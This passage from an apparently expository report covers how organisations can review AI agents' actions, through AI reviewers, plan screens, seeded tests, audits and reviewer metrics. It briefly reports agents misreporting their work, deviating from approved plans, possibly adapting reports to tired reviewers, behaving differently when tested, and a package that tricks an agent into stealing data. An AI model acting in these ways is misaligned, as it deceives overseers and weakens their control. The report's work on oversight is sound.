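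In simulations based on the same three people, the system lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback on their answers. Most of the benefit came from having learned when each person usually declines. Feedback mattered more when someone departed from their usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it passes to a person. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the person has recovered, and suggest passing on an occasional case to find out.

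### Thresholds with a guarantee

Instead of modelling the person, an organisation can choose how often the AI reviewer must agree with people and escalate whenever it can't promise that. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this for AI models that judge which of two texts is better:

1. Collect about 500 cases that people have already judged.
2. Have the AI model judge the same cases and estimate its confidence in each verdict.
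3. Start with a very strict confidence threshold. Among the cases above it, count how often the model disagrees with people, and add a margin for the small sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the disagreement plus the margin exceeds the chosen limit.

With a limit of 10%, the model should agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides. This guarantee can fail if the 500 cases happen to be unrepresentative, and the researchers set that risk at 10%. In 1,000 trials on text summaries, the method met the target 90.8% of the time.

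The method works with any reasonable measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves more cases undecided. Models were overconfident when asked directly how confident they were, so Jung and colleagues had each model imitate several human judges and used the agreement among them as its confidence. If a model was unsure, the case went to a stronger model before being left undecided. In the trials on summaries, the models together decided 55.7% of the cases. If the same share applied to the 720 requests an hour in the earlier example, people would still have about 320 to review.

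The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the 500. It held when the researchers tested it on texts from chatbots outside the original sample, but an agent with new tools may produce cases that differ much more.

The bigger problem is that the method guarantees only that the AI reviewer will agree with people, which doesn't ensure safety. People approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so a reviewer that approved everything, including every harmful action, would agree with them 97% of the time and meet a 90% target.

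A useful guarantee would have to cover harmful actions separately from harmless ones. To be 90% confident that an AI reviewer misses fewer than 10% of harmful actions, an organisation would need to test it on at least 22 of them with no misses. A reviewer that misses 10% would pass that test only about 10% of the time (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 22,000 randomly chosen actions to find 22 harmful ones.

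## Arranging the review so that a person can judge

After an organisation has chosen which cases go to a person, it has to decide who reviews them, what the reviewer sees on screen, and whether that person reviews plans, single actions or finished work.

### Do people judge plans better than commands?

The gap that Anthropic found between rejections of plans (39%) and of single commands (3%) may not reflect better attention, because a plan gives users more to disagree with. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices, and users would object to each one 3% of the time, as they do with single commands. The chance that they object to at least one is:

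1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

The same level of attention could therefore produce both figures. Rejecting a plan also loses little, because no work has started. The rate varies between products too. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans.

Plans still have a practical advantage, because the user reads one document instead of answering 16 prompts.

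That works only if the user reads the plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One of the ten later found that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

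Agents also don't always follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which often deviated from the plans in their instructions. Good plans helped the agents solve more problems, but poor ones were worse than no plan. Approving a plan therefore can't replace a later check on an irreversible action.

A convincing plan may even create trust that the agent doesn't deserve. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and then followed its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that involvement in planning does not support appropriate trust.

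Felder and colleagues built a plan screen, also called Waypoint, to direct attention to the parts that matter. It shows whether each of the agent's assumptions rests on a file in the project, an outside source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing. It also lists what the agent could not inspect, highlights unusual choices, and hides technical detail until the reviewer opens it.

Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control and readier to accept the plan, but they also spent longer on it. The study could not measure whether they were better at spotting bad plans, because the agents wrote the plans during the sessions and so there was no fixed set of known errors to catch.

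### Checking finished work or watching it happen

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. The reviewer can then see how related changes fit together, which is difficult when each one arrives as a separate prompt. Batch review suits reversible work, such as edits under version control, but not a deletion on a shared server.

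The batch also has to be small enough to read. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues had let an agent work without a plan and got "a huge changeset that I cannot review". In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), users wanted to check more often than just at the end but less often than at every step, and were content with fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate. One participant would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

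Some users prefer to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions switched off approvals entirely in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

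Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Most of the other common reasons were that the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Interrupting is evidently useful for steering an agent, but these figures do not measure how often it prevents harm.

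The length of a turn can also make it hard to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute could miss all of it. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and in vigilance experiments most of the decline in attention happens sooner than that.

An agent can also stop and ask the user a question. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Users don't have to watch the agent constantly to answer such questions, but an agent that is wrongly sure what the user meant won't ask.

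It therefore makes sense to use plans to settle what the user wants, batches to check reversible work, and single approvals for the few actions that nobody can undo. Watching the agent can add to these, but it is a poor final safeguard.

### How 17 developers supervise their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight.

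Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete, though some used the default settings. They planned with the agent and divided large jobs into parts that they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. Developers rarely monitored the agent as it worked, and noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. They talked most about reviewing the results afterwards. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

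Reviewing the results was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time looking for the place to change something as small as a font size. Whenever they asked for a correction, they also had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by using four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Why it is tempting | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of the work | A plan is shorter than the code | The agent departs from the plan |
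| Treating passing tests as proof of correctness | Test results are quick to read | The tests omit the case that matters |
| Skimming code, summaries and explanations | There is too much to read | The error is small or the summary is wrong |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar technology | The developer cannot judge it | The developer has no way to notice an error |

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models often make the same mistake.

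Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair given the amount of code, but the shortcuts can still let harm through, and the interviews cannot show how often they do. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the same company as the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which makes it more important to watch them work and harder to review the results.

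### Making reviewers think before they approve

Mitchell and colleagues propose adding some effort at important decisions. One way is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This addresses the problem seen in the earlier study of radiologists, who often adopted a wrong AI result when they saw it first.

The best-known test of this approach is the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It compared three designs that force people to think about AI advice, including one in which they decided before seeing it, with designs that only explained the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing people to think significantly reduced their reliance on wrong advice. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

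The added time depends on how many requests reach a person. If recording a view takes ten seconds, it adds two hours of work for 720 requests but only half a minute for three. Recording a view also suits some reviewers better than others. The user who asked for the clean-up can easily state which branches they meant, while a stranger must study the case before they have a view to record.

Another option is to ask the reviewer a question at a high-stakes point. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking, for example, what assumption the approval rests on. Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar approach with 214 people, who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

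One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted significantly fewer flawed results than the "what if" group, but neither differed significantly from the "Proceed" group. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone.

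The results also conflict. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw data, but its feedback was less accurate than that of the group with no question once a statistical model adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The experiment therefore only weakly supports adding such questions to approval screens.

It does show that user ratings are a poor guide to what works. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although the people who answered it accepted the largest number of flawed results. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questions seemed to add little effort.

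### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

Other proposals don't rely on reviewers noticing that their attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, dividing long tasks into shifts among several people, and rotating people between tasks. They also suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They argue for these measures but report no trials of them with people who review agents.

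The best evidence for breaks is still Mackworth's radar research, in which half an hour away from the display restored performance. Breaks are expensive if reviewers do no other work in them. The earlier example of 720 requests an hour needs six people reviewing at any time, so nine were enough if each spent 70% of their time reviewing. If they alternate half an hour of reviewing with half an hour away from it, the organisation needs 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 people. Reviewers could do other work during breaks, such as writing reports, but it is unclear whether this restores attention as well as rest does.

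To support rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a flight simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants monitored an automated engine display while they did two other tasks by hand. Partway through, some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, those participants detected significantly more of its failures than before.

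A reviewer of agents could similarly do one clean-up by hand during a day of approvals. The experiment suggests this could restore attention, but it lasted only 90 minutes, so it can't show whether such practice preserves skills over several years. Most teams can easily spare ten minutes for manual work. Regular days without AI would take much more time, and managers who bought agents to save time may not allow them.

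None of these measures suits a person who supervises their own agent, because nobody else can take the next shift. That person can more realistically let the agent stop at a safe point and resume after a break.

### When the reviewer gains from approval

The user who wants the branches gone by lunchtime has a reason to approve the deletion. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who benefit from an agent's output should not oversee it. They also want employers to remove productivity targets that discourage careful review.

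Good experimental evidence for separating these roles comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

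The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid the auditors from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from separating the auditors from the factories alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much.

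An independent reviewer of an agent's action doesn't know what the user meant and has to learn about the task while the agent waits. It is often better to divide the question among the people who can answer each part. The user can say whether the request included the shared server, and the colleagues who own the branches can say whether they still need them. This delays the deletion, and it is uncertain whether busy users would accept the delay except in serious cases.

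### Objections to designing around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Anthropic's data give the objection some support, because they suggest that experienced users change how they supervise agents. It is not known whether these users catch more harmful actions as a result.

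Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but reject the objection that these will solve the problem, because users need attention to make use of them and explanations can increase misplaced trust. Even a perfectly designed review screen can't help a reviewer who has worked too long or lacks the expertise.

An experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this reply. They designed a new screen for Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it to check the agent's answers. They found errors faster than with the existing screen, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than with the existing screen that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it shows why reviewers' confidence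 is a poor measure of a review screen.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that different users will always want conflicting things. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers may reward confident, easily skimmed reports, which would make the next review even less careful. This feedback loop is plausible, but they do not measure it.

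In Anthropic's experiment with testers, the AI reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, so it may be better to give people fewer decisions than to help them with every one. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are compatible with this, since they include automatic checks and limits that save people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

### Facts that do not come from the agent

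A clearer screen may not improve accuracy if it only repeats the agent's account of its work. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used Magentic-UI to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

A different task was to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed.

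Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways to summarise the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the steps, 52% when they had a text with citations, and 65% when they had a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

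Even the checklist depended on the agent's log. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the log recorded it as complete, including when the agent had not completed it. A summary made this way can help people find gaps in the agent's work, but not false entries in the log.

To reveal such errors, a screen needs information that would still be correct if the agent were mistaken, such as the server's record of who wrote the changes on a branch. Anthropic now gives its AI reviewer some information of this kind, which human reviewers also need. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the AI reviewer receives the project's current state from Git.

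Waypoint partly helps the developer judge the agent's assumptions. The agent labels the evidence for each assumption, so the label can be wrong too. But if the evidence is a file in the project, the developer can open it next to the plan with one click and check.

Some important facts are not in any system the agent can reach. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that a network restriction made impossible, and only another team's wiki mentioned the restriction. Another spoke of constraints that existed only "in someone's head". A review screen can't show these facts, but it can list what nobody has checked and name a person to ask.

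### Two screens for the same deletion

Suppose the agent wants to delete 12 branches from the shared server after the request to "clean up old branches". A bad screen might look like this:

> **Allow this command?**
>
> git push origin --delete login-test menu-fix search-v1 … (9 more)
>
> Agent's explanation: These branches are stale and no longer needed.
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Refuse]

Only the word "origin", Git's usual name for the remote copy of a project, shows that the branches are on a server. The screen hides nine of the names, including that of the branch a colleague keeps for a customer. The explanation is only the agent's own belief. "Always allow" can turn one careless click into a permanent rule, and "Refuse" doesn't let the user keep the useful part of the work.

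A better screen would ask what the user meant before it showed the agent's proposal:

> **Which branches did you want to clean up?**
>
> [Only those on my computer] [Those on the shared server too]

If the user chooses only their own computer, the system blocks the deletion on the server and the agent tidies the local branches. Otherwise, a second screen appears:

> **Delete 12 branches from the shared server?**
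>
> Information from the server at 14:02:
>
> - 10 branches are merged, so the main version contains their changes. [Show names]
> - release-4.2 has 14 unmerged changes. Last author: Priya.
> - export-tool has 3 unmerged changes. Last author: Tom.
>
> Undo: the server keeps no copy of deleted branches.
>
> Not checked: whether a customer or colleague still needs them.
>
> [Delete the 10 merged branches] [Delete those 10 and ask Priya and Tom about theirs] [Delete nothing]

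The second screen takes its facts from the server, so the agent's mistaken beliefs can't change them. It also gives the user options beyond yes and no, as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research had requested. Priya and Tom decide what happens to the unmerged work, and they have no reason to care whether someone else's list is tidy.

Nobody has tested these two screens, and they would be too slow for hundreds of requests an hour. For an occasional irreversible deletion, they add one click for the user and perhaps a day's wait for two of the branches. The approval should cover only the listed branches, in the state they were in at 14:02. If anyone adds work to one of them before the deletion runs, the system should keep that branch and ask again.

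## Testing whether the review works

The better of the two branch-deletion screens may not save any more branches in practice. An organisation that changes its screens, human reviewers or AI reviewer needs to know what share of harmful actions and what share of harmless actions the review stops. The approval rate gives neither figure. Better evidence can come from planting harmful requests, auditing a random sample of approvals, comparing what two reviewers find, and recording how reviewers behave.

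### Planting harmful requests

A seeded test is a known bad item placed among real ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the organisation already knows the right answer, it can count misses that would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthropic gave each of the 1,053 testers in its experiment one such test, but an organisation can also test its reviewers regularly as they work.

Approving a seeded test must never run the bad action, and clicking "Always allow" on one must not create a rule. The safest method is to change only the text on the screen, so that no harmful command exists for the system to run. Sending a real deletion and relying on a later safeguard to stop it is riskier, because the safeguard may fail. Once the reviewer has answered, the screen should reveal the test and show the real request it replaced. Otherwise the real action might go ahead without review, and a reviewer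 who refused the test might waste time investigating an attack that never happened.

The tests should come at random times throughout the shift, since a reviewer who catches everything at nine o'clock may catch little by noon. They should also vary in difficulty, from commands that are easy to recognise as dangerous, such as one that drops a production database, to harder cases. Willison (2026) describes a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some "model files" before running the package's tests, but the tool that fetches them steals data. If the screen doesn't show enough information for anyone to recognise the danger, a miss is evidence of a problem with the screen rather than with the reviewer.

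Good tests are hard to write. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so easy to catch that they didn't separate good systems from bad ones. Litvak made harder errors by deleting text, such as a sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. A similar test for agent actions could leave out the backup that normally comes before a database change.

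If every test is harmful, a reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. Tests should therefore include harmless requests that look suspicious, such as deleting a folder called "production-old" that contains only spare copies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is a useful model for comparing screens. In this 2026 experiment, each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to make 12 decisions on a mixture of unsafe and legitimate requests. The researchers also measured decision time, workload and whether people's confidence matched their accuracy.

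Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 seeded tests, a catch rate of 75%. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives the 95% interval, where p is the observed rate and n the number of tests:

[p + 1.96² ÷ 2n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + 1.96² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ n)

A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 tests has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86% for their catch rate. A colleague who catches 34 of 40 has an interval of 71% to 93%, so the difference between them may well be luck. With 160 tests and the same 75% catch rate, the first reviewer's interval would narrow to 68% to 81%.

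If one request in 50 is a test, a reviewer who reads 80 requests an hour sees 40 tests in 25 hours of work. At the earlier rate of one harmful request in 1,000, the reviewer would need 500 hours to see 40 real harmful requests.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports face the same problem, because real bombs are so rare that an airport can learn little from screeners' ordinary work about whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button to report a suspected threat and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without the added image. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags.

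Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8.

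The Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the airport's data well, predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Doubling the 100 tests to 200 gives 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. The reviewer in the earlier example would need 125 hours of work to complete them.

The tests became less informative as average scores rose, because there was less room for screeners to differ. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 tests per person in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The screeners may have improved, or may have recognised images they had seen before, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

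They also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so the scores helped to identify better screeners. But the scores overstated how well screeners would catch a real threat, because screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images.

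Some projected threat images look fake, which may make them easier to catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners rated a sample of these images and found visible artefacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. At least one of these flaws appeared in 34% of the images. A seeded command that names a server the organisation does not own would have the same weakness.

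Seeded tests can also show when people need a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, then fell faster.

The tests may improve the review as well as measure it, because they make harmful items less rare and give reviewers feedback. In that case, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. The tests can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system has indicated that it contains no projection. They recommend keeping the covert tests, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs. An organisation could test more than the approval screen by having an agent propose a harmful action inside a closed copy of its systems and checking whether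 the fixed checks, the AI reviewer or a person stops it.

### Auditing a random sample of approvals

Seeded tests cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. An audit can find others. The auditor chooses approved actions at random and examines each one with more time and information than the reviewer had.

A clean audit does not prove that no harmful approvals exist. If a share p of all approvals is harmful, the chance of finding none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the harmful share:

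upper limit ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor checks 300 sampled approvals and finds none harmful, up to 1% of all approvals could still be harmful. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no harmful approvals. At a minute each, that is 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. If the auditor finds one harmful approval, the upper limit on the harmful rate rises from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of samples, so ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 samples.

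Random audits are still weak protection against a disaster. If an organisation approves 720 requests an hour and 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful, it approves a harmful one about every 14 hours. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean samples, or about 25 years of one person's work. Random audits work for measuring common mistakes, but organisations should prevent rare disasters by limiting what the agent can do, and should make sure they can recover if one happens.

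Auditors also miss some harmful approvals. If an auditor recognises only 60% of them, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.6n), or 5 ÷ n, and the number of samples needed rises from 30,000 to 50,000. The organisation can estimate the auditor's catch rate by planting known harmful approvals in the sample. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, similarly used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to check an automated monitor. It treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor might still miss some cases.

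It makes sense to sample high-stakes actions more heavily. An auditor could check every approved change to a production database and one in 100 file edits. The auditor should keep the results separate or weight them by how common each kind of action is, so that the database changes don't distort the overall rate.

Combining an audit with the record of refusals gives an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose reviewers refuse 40 harmful requests in a month and approve 100,000 requests. An audit of 2,000 approvals finds two that were harmful, which suggests about 100 in total. The reviewers would then have caught 40 of about 140 harmful requests, or 29%. Because the estimate is based on only two cases, the real number of harmful approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 360, and the catch rate anywhere from 10% to 77%.

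*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), advises organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerated errors. It's best to settle these before the audit starts, since an auditor who can stop at any time may stop when the results look good. The ICO also recommends logging every decision in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. It suggests "mystery shopping" as an optional measure, using deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

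### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people who review the same work separately can estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 problems, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds. If the first reviewer's 20 problems are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30:

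estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different problems, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones they catch later.

The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 37.5 with eight shared problems and 25 with 12. Before calculating it, the two reviewers must agree on what counts as the same problem and remove false alarms, because a false alarm on one list makes the estimate too high.

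The calculation assumes that a problem one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the work contains another 20 problems that neither reviewer can recognise. Their lists stay the same and the estimate remains 30, but the true total is 50. (Reviewers who look for different things, such as security and cost, can cause the opposite error, because their lists hardly overlap.)

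Anthropic's experiment provides a check on the formula, because the total number of dangerous commands, 1,053, is known. The formula estimates the total as 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978, which implies that 35 commands were missed by both the testers and the AI reviewer, but the actual number was 110.

Two AI reviewers are especially likely to have this problem, since language models often make the same mistakes. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One paper, for example, was missing its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Litvak could count these misses only because the errors were planted. On ordinary work, the estimate from two reviewers is better treated as a minimum, and a third reviewer with a different background may find more errors than another copy of the first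 would.

### Signs in reviewers' behaviour

Seeded tests and audits take time to produce enough results, but review software can record how reviewers behave on every request. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review time, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake.

Review time is most useful when compared with the length and difficulty of the request. A 300-word report takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after four seconds cannot have read it all. Average review time can hide whether a reviewer spends longer on difficult requests. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every request has the same average as one who spends five seconds on each of 95 routine requests and 305 seconds on each of five difficult ones.

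Mitchell and colleagues think reviewers may be paying less attention if review time falls while the approval rate stays the same. They are also concerned if reviewers do not spend longer on more complex agent work. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, notes that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, and therefore reports each type of action separately. An organisation can do the same, since four seconds may be enough to approve a routine test run but not the deletion of a database.

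A falling refusal rate can have several causes. Reviewers may have stopped objecting, the agent may be proposing fewer bad actions, or users may have started interrupting the agent before it asks for approval. Seeded tests can help distinguish these causes because the organisation controls their difficulty. If reviewers refuse fewer real requests but catch as many seeded ones as before, the agent has probably improved.

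Reviewers should ask for more information more often as the stakes rise. A reviewer who opens the details of 40% of deletions and 2% of file edits is evidently distinguishing between them. A reviewer who never opens the details may be inattentive, although a good screen may already show everything they need.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer shows signs of fatigue. Such a change could mean the agent is adapting to weaker oversight. The organisation would have to compare reports on similar tasks, because the agent may just be working on easier ones late in the day.

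### Objections to measuring reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. This is a serious objection, especially because small samples can lead to unfair judgements. A reviewer who catches 75% of tests will miss both of two consecutive tests about 6% of the time. An organisation can reduce the harm by telling reviewers what it records, reporting most results for groups, and responding to missed tests with a break, a different task or training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. It still has to identify individual reviewers to know who needs a break.

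Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. They can then score well and still miss real harm, so somebody has to keep writing new tests based on recent incidents. It is reasonable to tell reviewers that tests occur, as the airport did, but not when they will occur.

Any of these measures can become a target. A reviewer judged by review time can leave each request open while doing something else, and one judged by refusals can refuse a few harmless requests a day. This is a good reason to use behavioural signs only to decide where to test or audit, and not as targets. Catch rates are harder to manipulate if the tests include harmless requests.

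Testing AI reviewers poses a related difficulty, because AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The effect on test results is hard to predict. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The study covered agents, not AI reviewers, so it is uncertain whether a reviewer's score would also be too low. Using unaltered records of real work should make a test harder to recognise, and audits of real approvals avoid the problem because they check decisions the reviewer has already made.

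Mitchell and colleagues suggest deleting a file and then asking an agent to summarise it, to see whether the agent admits that it can't. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends treating a failure on a planted test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating, because an ambiguous test or a software bug can also cause one.

### Warning signs and how to check them

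| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Review time halves but the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers know the work better | Seeded tests as hard as those before the change |
| Refusals fall from 3% to 1% | The agent proposes fewer bad actions | Seeded tests of constant difficulty, plus an audit of approvals |
| Risky requests take no longer than routine ones | The screen makes the danger obvious | Seeded requests whose danger appears only in the details |
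| Nobody asks for more information | The screen already shows enough | Seeded requests that lack a necessary fact |
| Reviewers catch every seeded test | They are very good | New, harder tests written by somebody else |
| Reviewers refuse less towards the end of a shift | Late requests are safer | The same mixture of seeded tests at random times |
| Audits find nothing for months | Harmful approvals are rare | Known harmful approvals planted in the auditor's sample |
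| Two reviewers report almost the same problems | Few problems remain | Planted problems of a kind neither has reported |
| The AI reviewer suddenly blocks more actions | The agents have started riskier work | A human check of randomly chosen blocks, plus a rerun of earlier tests |

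## Who answers for actions that no person reviewed

Even a well-tested review lets some harm through, and the people harmed will want somebody to answer for it. A person who approved the action seems the obvious choice, but in OpenAI's snapshot, only three of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. Responsibility for the others has to be based on something other than a person's approval.

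### Blaming the nearest person

An organisation can name a reviewer anyway and hold that person responsible for everything the agent does. The reviewer then risks becoming what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues add that the blamed person shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better able to prevent the accident.

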